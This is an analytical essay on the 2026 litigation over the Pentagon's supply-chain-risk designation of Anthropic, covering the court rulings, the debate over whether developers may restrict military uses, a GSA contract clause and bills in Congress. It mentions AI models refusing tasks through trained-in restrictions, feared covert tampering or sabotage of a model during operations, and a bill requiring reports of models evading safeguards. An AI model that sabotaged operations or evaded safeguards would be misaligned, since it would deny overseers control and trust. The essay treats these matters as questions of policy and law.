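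The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused quietly. It pointed out that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without trouble until it refused the contract term. Lin replied that Anthropic's restrictions had also been in place for two years without trouble, and that the public argument was the new element in early 2026. But the Pentagon's demand to remove the restrictions was also fairly new, so the history fits the government's explanation about as well as hers. The memorandum's complaint about the press is better evidence for her view.

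The government also argued, reasonably, that if it had wanted to punish speech, it would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic spoke out. Lin saw two separate efforts. Michael was exchanging contract drafts with Dario Amodei while Hegseth was threatening the company. She found it plausible that officials would have quietly signed a deal after punishing Anthropic in public, and thought this made the measures look more retaliatory.

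Courts usually give the government more freedom to restrict its contractors' speech than the general public's. Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply, because a permanent ban across all agencies and an order to private companies went far beyond ending a contract. She wrote that Anthropic would have won under that test too. At the July hearing, the government's lawyer would not give a yes or no answer on whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

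### No hearing, and a statute that did not fit

Lin also ruled that the government should have heard Anthropic before acting. The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process covers a company when the government both damages its reputation and takes away a legal right. The government had labeled Anthropic an adversary and ended its right to compete for federal work.

Lin relied heavily on the D.C. Circuit's precedents for this part of the ruling. Nine days earlier, that court had decided a case about Hesai, a technology company on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies". As Lin described it, officials who want to label a company a security risk must first disclose their unclassified evidence and let the company rebut it, unless they can show a particular need for speed. Freezing a suspected terrorist group's money, for example, requires speed because a warning would let the group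 move the money. Lin found no comparable urgency here, since the Pentagon itself decided when to install any new version of Claude.

A hearing might well have changed the result, because Anthropic could easily have dispelled the main concern in the memorandum, which was that the company would disable or alter Claude during an operation.

The designation failed under section 3252 as well. Michael had argued that Anthropic sought an "operational veto" by "embedding unreasonably restrictive terms", and that this met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. Lin read the statute as a defense against hidden attacks, such as counterfeit parts or malicious code, not against a company that openly states its terms. In its 2012 instructions for the law, the Pentagon described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

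The government argued that a supplier as hostile as Anthropic might resort to sabotage if it didn't get its way. Lin found nothing to support inferring a risk of secret tampering from open disagreement. The government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and many defense software vendors could try to hide something in an update. Anthropic differed from them only in asking questions and publicly explaining why it had refused.

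The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss a milder measure. The regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating with Anthropic. He finished it one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation, and Hegseth signed the formal decision the next day. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

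One milder measure was to stop buying Claude. The government objected that this would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. That was a fair point, since Claude had reached classified networks inside another company's software. But Michael never mentioned the problem in his memorandum, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules also include ways to handle risky subcontractors.

Hegseth's order that military contractors end all business with Anthropic was the easiest part of the case. The government conceded that no statute authorized the order and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, which she declined to do.

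Anthropic completely lost one claim, that Trump had no power to order every federal agency to stop using its products. Lin held that the company had not proved this, because it cited a few procurement statutes only in passing, and a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. The loss had little immediate effect, because she found the same order unlawful as retaliation. But it leaves room for a future president to ban a supplier from every agency with an order that is worded more carefully and contains no insults.

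### The appeals court refuses to suspend the exclusion

The D.C. Circuit was less receptive. On 11 March Anthropic asked it to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April.

They decided mainly by weighing the possible harms. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict". Anthropic had estimated its possible losses at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but "contained" is a more reasonable description given that Lin had already blocked the broadest measures two weeks earlier, including Hegseth's order to contractors.

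The court's denial of a stay did not settle who was right. The judges acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" about the Act, as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported, and they expedited it. But they had already identified the company's refusal as the "impetus" for its exclusion, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The First Amendment claim was later decided on the basis of that description.

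At the argument on 19 May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions fit the competitors' models just as well, so the court needed another justification for excluding Anthropic alone. Henderson called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach", Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*.

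### The majority: no bad motive needed

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it.

Anthropic had argued that the Supply Chain Security Act protects against hostile states and other bad actors, and that an American company with no ties to foreign adversaries could not be a risk under it. The majority rejected this after examining the definition word by word, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group, filed a brief supporting Anthropic and is predictably alarmed by the ruling, but it quotes the opinion at the important points.

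The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither meaning requires malice or secrecy, so a supplier could be a risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

Under these meanings, the statute covers ordinary model training. Anthropic arranges the product's design when it trains Claude to decline a task, and a function is denied when Claude then declines that task for a user. Anthropic openly admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, so the majority needed no evidence of a hidden switch or a plan for sabotage. The majority added that such restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing work for government users.

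The majority also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation, which it said left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. This evidence is weaker, because Michael himself had written that the existing terms permitted that use. An executive's question to a software vendor could still have worried commanders, but it could not have affected how Claude performed.

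There is a decent practical case for ignoring motive. If software refuses an order during a battle, the soldier relying on it is in the same danger whether the programmer was a foreign spy or a sincere pacifist. Motives are also hard to prove, and a military shouldn't have to wait for proof before protecting itself.

The wording is more of a problem for the majority. The Act lists "maliciously introduce unwanted function" as one kind of risk. If "manipulate" covers any deliberate arrangement of a product, it would also cover introducing an unwanted function without malice, and the word "maliciously" would be redundant. The majority can reply that "extract data", which Congress added in 2018, doesn't require malice either. A phone app can openly collect its users' locations and still be a security problem.

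### Why the majority saw no retaliation

The majority agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion was a serious penalty, but disagreed that the advocacy caused the exclusion. "We can discern no causal connection between the two," Katsas wrote, in a passage quoted by Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

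Katsas relied on the order of events. The Pentagon gave Anthropic its July 2025 agreement even though the company had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and it kept negotiating after Amodei published his January essay on AI and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon acted against Anthropic only after he refused the "all lawful uses" term on 26 February. Hegseth's post was full of insults, but Katsas thought such rhetoric is seldom a good guide to whether an official action is lawful. Hegseth also used the post to demand full access to Claude and accuse Anthropic of seeking a veto, so Katsas concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual".

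The timing can't settle this disagreement, because Amodei refused the term and criticized the Pentagon's demand in the same public statement. A company that refused the term without public criticism would have been a useful comparison. OpenAI is a rough example of the opposite case. It publicly opposed the designation and announced red lines similar to Anthropic's, but it accepted "all lawful purposes", and the Pentagon gave it more work. This favors Katsas's explanation, although OpenAI was much politer about the Pentagon.

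Lin had a good counterargument in the government's own filings. The government told her that it feared Anthropic might secretly change a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this as a concession that accepting the term on 27 February would not have prevented the designation. If so, Anthropic's refusal can't fully explain the designation. But Hegseth's ultimatum had offered to spare the company the designation if it accepted the term. If he meant it, he can't have been very worried about secret tampering, because accepting the term wouldn't have changed what Anthropic's engineers were able to do.

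The majority's reading of the Act avoids this problem because an open restriction can itself be the risk, so the Pentagon doesn't have to suspect a secret one. The majority's two main conclusions, that the exclusion was about the contract and that a dispute about the contract is also a matter of national security, therefore depend on each other.

The majority also rejected the due process claim, holding that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and its reasons and then given it a fair chance to object. Anthropic received notice on 4 March and the formal determination on 19 March, according to its brief (Anthropic, 2026). The D.C. Circuit's docket shows that the Pentagon had answered Anthropic's request for reconsideration by early June. Anthropic's chance to object therefore came after the exclusion had taken effect. The Act allows this order when the need is urgent,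 but Lin had found no urgency in the section 3252 designation, which Hegseth signed on the same day.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the Act gave the Pentagon no power to exclude Anthropic for this reason. CCIA reports that she applied the same rules for interpreting statutes as the majority and also looked at the law's history in Congress, but reached the opposite conclusion. In her view, Congress wanted to stop "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had deceived nobody, since it had published its restrictions, put them in its contracts and defended them to Hegseth in person.

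Henderson also objected to what the majority's reading would do to other suppliers. The Act describes a *risk* that someone "may" manipulate a product. Under what she called the Pentagon's "sterilized definition", a contractor meets that description as soon as it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Because such a contractor has already said what it will do, it poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Henderson thought this absurd. People normally speak of a supply-chain risk when they fear a supplier may do something it hasn't told them about, but this supplier had stated in writing what it would do.

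Her reading can also account for "any person". It would cover a corrupt engineer at a loyal American company, because the engineer acts with hostile intent even though the employer does not. So Congress could have dropped the word "adversary" without making every uncooperative supplier a security risk.

Requiring deception has its own drawback, though. Suppose a software company announced that it would remotely shut down its product if the United States went to war with a certain country. The Pentagon would have good reason to remove the product from its networks. But if the Act covers only deceptive acts, officials would have to use their ordinary purchasing powers, because the company had been open about its plan. Those powers might be enough, but it would be strange for a supply-chain security law not to cover such a threat.

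Because Henderson found that the statute did not authorize the exclusion, she did not decide whether it also violated the First Amendment. The panel divided two to one on the statute, and only the other two judges ruled on the First Amendment retaliation claim.

### A supplier that openly forbids one use

A hypothetical company sells the Army translation software. The company opposes harsh interrogation, so it has programmed the software to stop when it detects an interrogation transcript. The company discloses this limit on its website, in the manual and in the contract, and the Army knew about it when it bought the software. A year later, the Army asks the company to remove the limit, and the company refuses.

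This company isn't an adversary and hasn't subverted anything, so under Lin's reading of section 3252 it is not a supply-chain risk, though the Army can still buy different software.

Under the majority's reading of the Supply Chain Security Act, the company easily meets the definition, whatever its reasons. It is a "person", it skillfully arranged the software's design, and the software will not perform a task the Army wants. The company already met the definition on the day of the sale, when the Army was happy with the product.

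The Pentagon would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work. For example, if another company's software could translate the interrogations, the Army could buy it for the interrogators and keep the first product for everything else. This requirement should protect the company, but Anthropic's case makes it hard to count on. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, and the majority still upheld Anthropic's exclusion. The majority also said that judges owe the Pentagon "more deference" on national security.

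If instead the software translates everything and only the contract forbids using it on interrogations, the company is still refusing a use, but it has not changed the product's design, so it is harder to say what it has manipulated. Anthropic's position was closer to this, since its two restrictions were purely contractual. The majority addressed this difficulty by noting that Anthropic generally trains restrictions into Claude, so it might do the same for these two uses in a later version. That is a fair prediction about a company with strong views, and the Act does refer to risk. But Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic had tried to interfere with military operations or planned to.

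OpenAI says its classifiers could block a request as an officer makes it, which Anthropic could not do on a Pentagon network. Under the majority's definitions, OpenAI therefore manipulates the operation of its product to deny a function, arguably more directly than Anthropic does. The Pentagon has not treated OpenAI as a risk and presumably doesn't want to. But if the definitions cover both companies, they cannot explain why only Anthropic is excluded. The Pentagon decides which companies to exclude, and judges will mostly defer to its decision.

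CCIA fears that the ruling turns the Act into a "potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement". Such coercion could happen without any formal threat. The hypothetical company's lawyers would advise it that if it refused the Army's request, it might lose both the Army contract and the business of every contractor that uses its software on Pentagon systems. Many companies would give up the limit after hearing that advice.

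### Where the rulings agree and conflict

Both courts accepted that the Pentagon may stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes. Lin wrote that it is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Katsas wrote that the First Amendment did not require the Pentagon to continue a relationship it considered dangerous. Neither court gave developers a right to refuse a use and keep the contract. Lin's ruling on speech protects a company's public explanation of its refusal but not the refusal itself.

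The two courts reached different answers on whether the Pentagon may treat a supplier's refusal as a security risk, a finding that lets it bar other companies from using the supplier's product in their work for the department. Lin could be right about section 3252 and Katsas about the Supply Chain Security Act, because the word "adversary" appears in only one of the statutes. In practice the narrower statute matters much less, because the Pentagon can choose to use the broader one against a supplier of information technology.

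The courts' conflicting views on retaliation are harder to reconcile. Lin had more evidence of a wish to punish, because she reviewed Trump's and Hegseth's orders as well as a designation. But both courts read Hegseth's post of 27 February and drew opposite conclusions about why he excluded the company.

### The position in December 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the dispute over the Act is essentially about whether to rely on a dictionary definition or on the record of what concerned Congress. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases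 are a small sample, and appeals courts turn down most such requests, but the split panel and the novelty of the question improve Anthropic's chances. The request was apparently still pending in early December.

The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, on 2 April, but did not ask for an emergency suspension. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. An appeal against the August judgment would matter more, because a permanent injunction normally replaces a temporary one. It is unclear whether the government has filed such an appeal. The Ninth Circuit would not have to follow the D.C. Circuit on either the statute or the speech claim. If it agreed with Lin about retaliation, two appeals courts would have given opposite answers about the same events, and the Supreme Court often takes up such conflicts.

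Until a higher court rules otherwise, the Supply Chain Security Act exclusion keeps Claude off the Pentagon's information systems and out of contractors' work on them. Lin's judgment bars the government from using Trump's order to extend the ban to civilian agencies, or Hegseth's order to extend it to contractors' private business.

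## The argument over who should set the limits: companies, the Pentagon or Congress

The two courts decided what particular statutes let the Pentagon do to Anthropic, but not whether a software company should have any say in how a military uses its product. Civil liberties groups, a think tank close to the administration, technology trade associations and members of Congress have given very different answers to that question.

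### A company's refusal as a check on the state

A government that wants to spy on its own people, or use force against them, has always needed many analysts to read the files, clerks to keep the lists and soldiers to carry out the orders. Any of them can resign, stall or call a reporter. Nobody elected these people either, but a program that needs a thousand willing employees is hard to keep secret and hard to run if they think it is wrong.

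An obedient model removes the need for most of those employees. Profiling a city of a million adults by hand would take 1,000 analysts a full year, but ten might manage it if AI agents did the matching, and ten loyal people are much easier to find than a thousand. The developer is then one of the few outsiders whose cooperation the government still needs, so its refusal can partly replace that of reluctant clerks. Dario Amodei described a related worry in his January essay.

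In March, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, gave the D.C. Circuit evidence for this worry. Their lawyers included Samir Jain and Jake Laperruque, who had also criticized OpenAI's contract. According to the groups' *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), by January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency had been buying location data from American phones for two and a half years, and its staff needed only internal approval to search it. Five parts of the Pentagon have bought access to records that can reveal people's web browsing. Customs and Border Protection already uses software to study drivers' travel patterns and pick out "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop and search.

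The two groups argue that the Pentagon's assurance that it wants AI only for lawful uses is "cold comfort" because so much of this collection is lawful. Even a 2022 advisory panel for the Director of National Intelligence wrote that the government would "never have been permitted to compel billions of people" to carry tracking devices, yet smartphones have had that effect.

Much of this evidence predates today's models. It shows that the Pentagon has the data for mass profiling, but not that it planned to use Claude to do it. The ACLU and CDT argue more for limits in general than for a company's right to set them, and their complaint that privacy law is outdated is largely an argument for new legislation.

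However, a chief executive is a poor substitute for a thousand clerks with different views, because the executive makes one decision for every copy of the model, under pressure from investors and competitors. Google, for example, kept its pledge on weapons for less than seven years.

Defenders of refusal can reply that it is a limited power. Anthropic can't order anyone's arrest or launch a strike, so even a foolish refusal only leaves the government without one company's help. That is reassuring about surveillance, where a mistaken refusal would probably leave an office without some files, but less so about weapons, because sailors can die if they lack the software to shoot down an incoming missile.

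### The objection to "a private veto"

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer restated the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), after Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that it cannot reasonably expect to become "embedded in military systems while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

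Thayer therefore objects mainly to dependence on suppliers, which is a real problem. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, even though other suppliers were willing to provide models and Anthropic offered to help. A supplier that made new demands during such a period would have a lot of leverage.

Some of the Pentagon's critics share this worry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, who later criticized the wording of Google's classified contract, wrote about a similar problem in missile defense. Technology companies had pitched a system that they would own and the Pentagon would license by subscription, which raised fears that a contractor could shut it off or restrict it. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) explains that the defense policy act for fiscal 2026 bans that arrangement and lets only federal employees and members of the armed forces decide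 whether to fire. The act does not address the Maven Smart System, which Palantir owns and the Army licenses.

Critics of a developer's veto can also argue that anyone who fears the concentration of power in AI that obeys a president without question should also fear AI that obeys a company. Human analysts make decisions separately, but a developer that changes its training affects every later copy of the model at once. If an army came to depend on one model, the few people who write its instructions would have a kind of influence that no general has. Heidy Khlaaf made much the same point about xAI's control over Grok.

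Thayer's argument fits Anthropic's conduct less well. The company's two restrictions were already in its terms when the Pentagon adopted Claude, so it was not claiming a new power over a locked-in customer. AFPI answers that a vendor's ability to "withhold, alter, or condition access" creates a risk even if the vendor has no plan for sabotage. But every frontier developer poses that risk, and the usual remedy is to keep a second supplier ready.

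Thayer also wrote that "those most accountable to the American people" should define the terms of war. But the Pentagon has withheld most of its classified AI contracts from voters, who can't hold officials accountable for what they don't know about. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts either, so the secrecy doesn't make a company a better judge.

Developers could also have a smaller role, in which they warn the Pentagon about faults but it can overrule them. The retired general Jack Shanahan came close to proposing this when he asked for evidence from the companies' internal tests. Amodei's doubts about the reliability of autonomous weapons would be suitable as a warning of this kind. Outsiders can find such faults too. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) cites research suggesting that models acting as military decision-makers tend to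 escalate rapidly under time pressure. But a warning would not have settled the dispute over surveillance, which was not mainly about Claude's reliability.

### When a refusal can stop a use

Before a company delivers a model, it can stop a use by refusing to sell, provided that the Pentagon can't get a comparable model elsewhere and the company can survive any government retaliation. After delivery, it also needs an enforceable term that forbids the use and some way to learn of breaches. Anthropic had such terms and survived the penalty, but it couldn't see what users were doing, and the Pentagon had other suppliers.

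Suppose the Pentagon has four suppliers and one of its offices wants those million profiles. Anthropic refuses, but the other three accept any lawful use. Even if one of the three has classifiers that block the project and another has a contract that discourages it, the office can buy from the third, so the whole department is limited only by its loosest contract.

Anthropic's refusal could even make the result worse. If Claude attached the wrong name to 2% of the phones and the substitute did so for 5%, the office would still get its million profiles, but 50,000 of them would contain a stranger's movements, rather than 20,000. Anthropic could fairly say that it isn't responsible for what another company sells, but the people in the files would be no better off.

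To stop the project, all four companies would have to refuse. If each had an independent 50% chance of refusing, all four would do so about 6% of the time. At 80% each, the chance is only 41%, and with eight suppliers it falls to 17%. Real companies don't decide independently, because each watches what happens to the others. One company's public refusal may embolden a competitor, though seeing that company publicly punished would probably frighten it. The companies could agree to refuse together, but antitrust law makes such agreements between competitors risky. Even then, the Pentagon could run an open-source model on its own computers.

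One company's refusal can still give reporters, courts and legislators time to act while the office builds the substitute into its software, which might take six months. A refusal is much less effective if the office already has a copy of the first company's model, as the Pentagon did with Claude, because the office could ignore the contract and keep using the model.

The size of the penalty brought the technology industry's trade associations into the case. TechNet and three other groups objected to how the Pentagon had treated a supplier that tried to control military uses, though they didn't argue that suppliers should have that control. They wrote in *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that technology companies "will rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government is worth the risk if an agency can turn a contract dispute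 into a supply-chain finding. They also noted that the Supply Chain Security Act lets an agency act on a single procurement or a class of them, which suggests that the Pentagon had narrower options.

The associations had their own costs in mind, since many of their members sell the government products that include Claude or were made with its help. Their prediction has not obviously come true, because eight technology companies made agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks in May. But fear of a designation may affect the terms companies accept more than their willingness to sell, and outsiders would probably never learn which limits a supplier chose not to request.

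### A "lawful purpose" clause for civilian agencies

The administration also tried to settle the question through procurement rules. On 6 March 2026, a week after President Trump's order against Anthropic, the General Services Administration circulated a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that its contracting officers would have had to include in contracts for AI capabilities.

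The draft would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a company's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. It would also have barred the system from refusing to answer because of the supplier's discretionary policies. This went further than a demand to delete a usage policy, because a developer couldn't have kept its limit by training it into the model instead.

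The law firm Baker Botts pointed out that a small reseller, such as a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs, would have to certify that its AI supplier complied with the whole clause. But such a company typically buys access to the model under click-through terms that it has no power to negotiate.

GSA dropped both provisions in its 17 June revision. Under the revised clause, the government could use a system only for the purposes and scope of work in the contract, and would get only the commercially available features needed for those uses, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. An agency that bought a chatbot to draft letters couldn't claim a right to track people with it, or insist on a special version without the usual refusals. The government would also have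 to give the supplier written notice and a chance to fix problems before ending a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

This is a sharp retreat from the term that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing. Contractors' objections probably contributed, since lawyers had flagged both provisions as serious problems for companies selling commercial AI. But an agency could still write a very broad purpose into its contract, and Hegseth's order still governs the Pentagon's own contracts. The June text was also only a proposal. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) says it would create obligations only "if finalized".

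### What Congress has proposed

A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used, so the Pentagon could not get around a limit by switching companies, as it can when a single company refuses. In October, Allison McManus argued in the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* that Congress should write "robust guardrails" into the annual defense policy act for fiscal 2027. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between lawmakers and the Pentagon, which gave Congress other reasons to assert itself.

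Congress had already made a modest start with the act for fiscal 2026, which requires the Pentagon to tell the defense committees when it waives the weapons review under Directive 3000.09, why, and how long it expects the waiver to last. Toh noted that the act does not limit such waivers. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the act also requires a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard way of assessing the models that the Pentagon uses.

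The proposals of 2026 would go further:

| Proposal | Main provisions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's defense bill for fiscal 2027 | Human control of autonomous weapons; no AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons; a ban on some domestic surveillance | Committee approved it on 10 June; not law |
| House defense bill for fiscal 2027 | In the committee's version, an update of Directive 3000.09 that would extend it to mission planning | House had passed its bill by mid-October; not law |
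| Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June | No use of AI to target nuclear weapons | Senate committee left this ban out of its defense bill; not law |
| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act | Security and incident reports from large AI contractors | Two senators had proposed it by October; not law |

The Senate committee's text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the text also includes much of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted humans to keep authority over lethal force. According to Arms Control Today, operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would have to record which targets it selected and why, and the Pentagon would keep a database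 of failures and near misses.

The committee would also ban the use of AI to "monitor, track, profile or target" people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). As described, the ban would make the city-wide profiles illegal whichever company supplied the model, even if the Pentagon had bought the data lawfully. But its reach would depend largely on the definitions and exceptions, and Arms Control Today found the bill less specific about surveillance than other Democratic proposals.

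Anthropic's supporters would get much less on weapons. The committee requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the directive leaves undefined, although the new requirements would give it more substance. The committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Drones that find and kill enemy soldiers without further approval could therefore remain legal, as long as operators could supervise them and step in. This supports Thayer's argument, because elected legislators who wanted limits on military AI still stopped well short of Anthropic's ban, but it doesn't show that Claude was reliable enough to choose targets.

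The House committee deferred more to the Pentagon but addressed a gap that the Senate's focus on weapons could leave. Under its version, the revised directive would cover mission planning and target selection, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. An AI agent that picks targets inside command software would then be harder to treat as outside the rules. Members also wanted speed, and the House Armed Services subcommittee text places the policy update right after a "Rapid Deployment Framework" for AI models. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate version was still the committee's, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

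Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, instead proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to report who can access their model weights and disclose cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt. Companies would have 72 hours to report national security incidents such as stolen weights, and would have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

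The $100 million threshold could cause trouble. All four awards of July 2025 would qualify if it refers to an agreement's ceiling, but none would on the public record if it refers to committed money, since that record shows about $2 million for each. The companies would also send their reports to the Pentagon, which would help officials spot a dangerous supplier but wouldn't help a supplier or the public spot a forbidden use.

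Enforcement is the main weakness of relying on Congress. The Senate committee would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that autonomous weapons behave as expected, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The ACLU and CDT argue that agencies regularly exploit loopholes in privacy laws, and agencies could do the same with a new law. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed the Senate's interest but warned of important gaps in the protection of civilians.

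A statute is still harder for the Pentagon to escape than a directive, which it can rewrite by itself, or a contract, whose limits it can avoid by changing suppliers. Congress can also demand records and cut off money. It could settle the question that divided the D.C. Circuit by stating whether a supplier that openly forbids a use is a supply-chain risk.

Critics of this approach have a stronger argument when they say it is too slow. The Pentagon lined up eight suppliers for its classified networks within about two months of excluding Anthropic. More than nine months after the exclusion, Congress had enacted none of the new limits, so any restriction beyond existing law and Pentagon policy still had to come from the suppliers' contracts or the models themselves.
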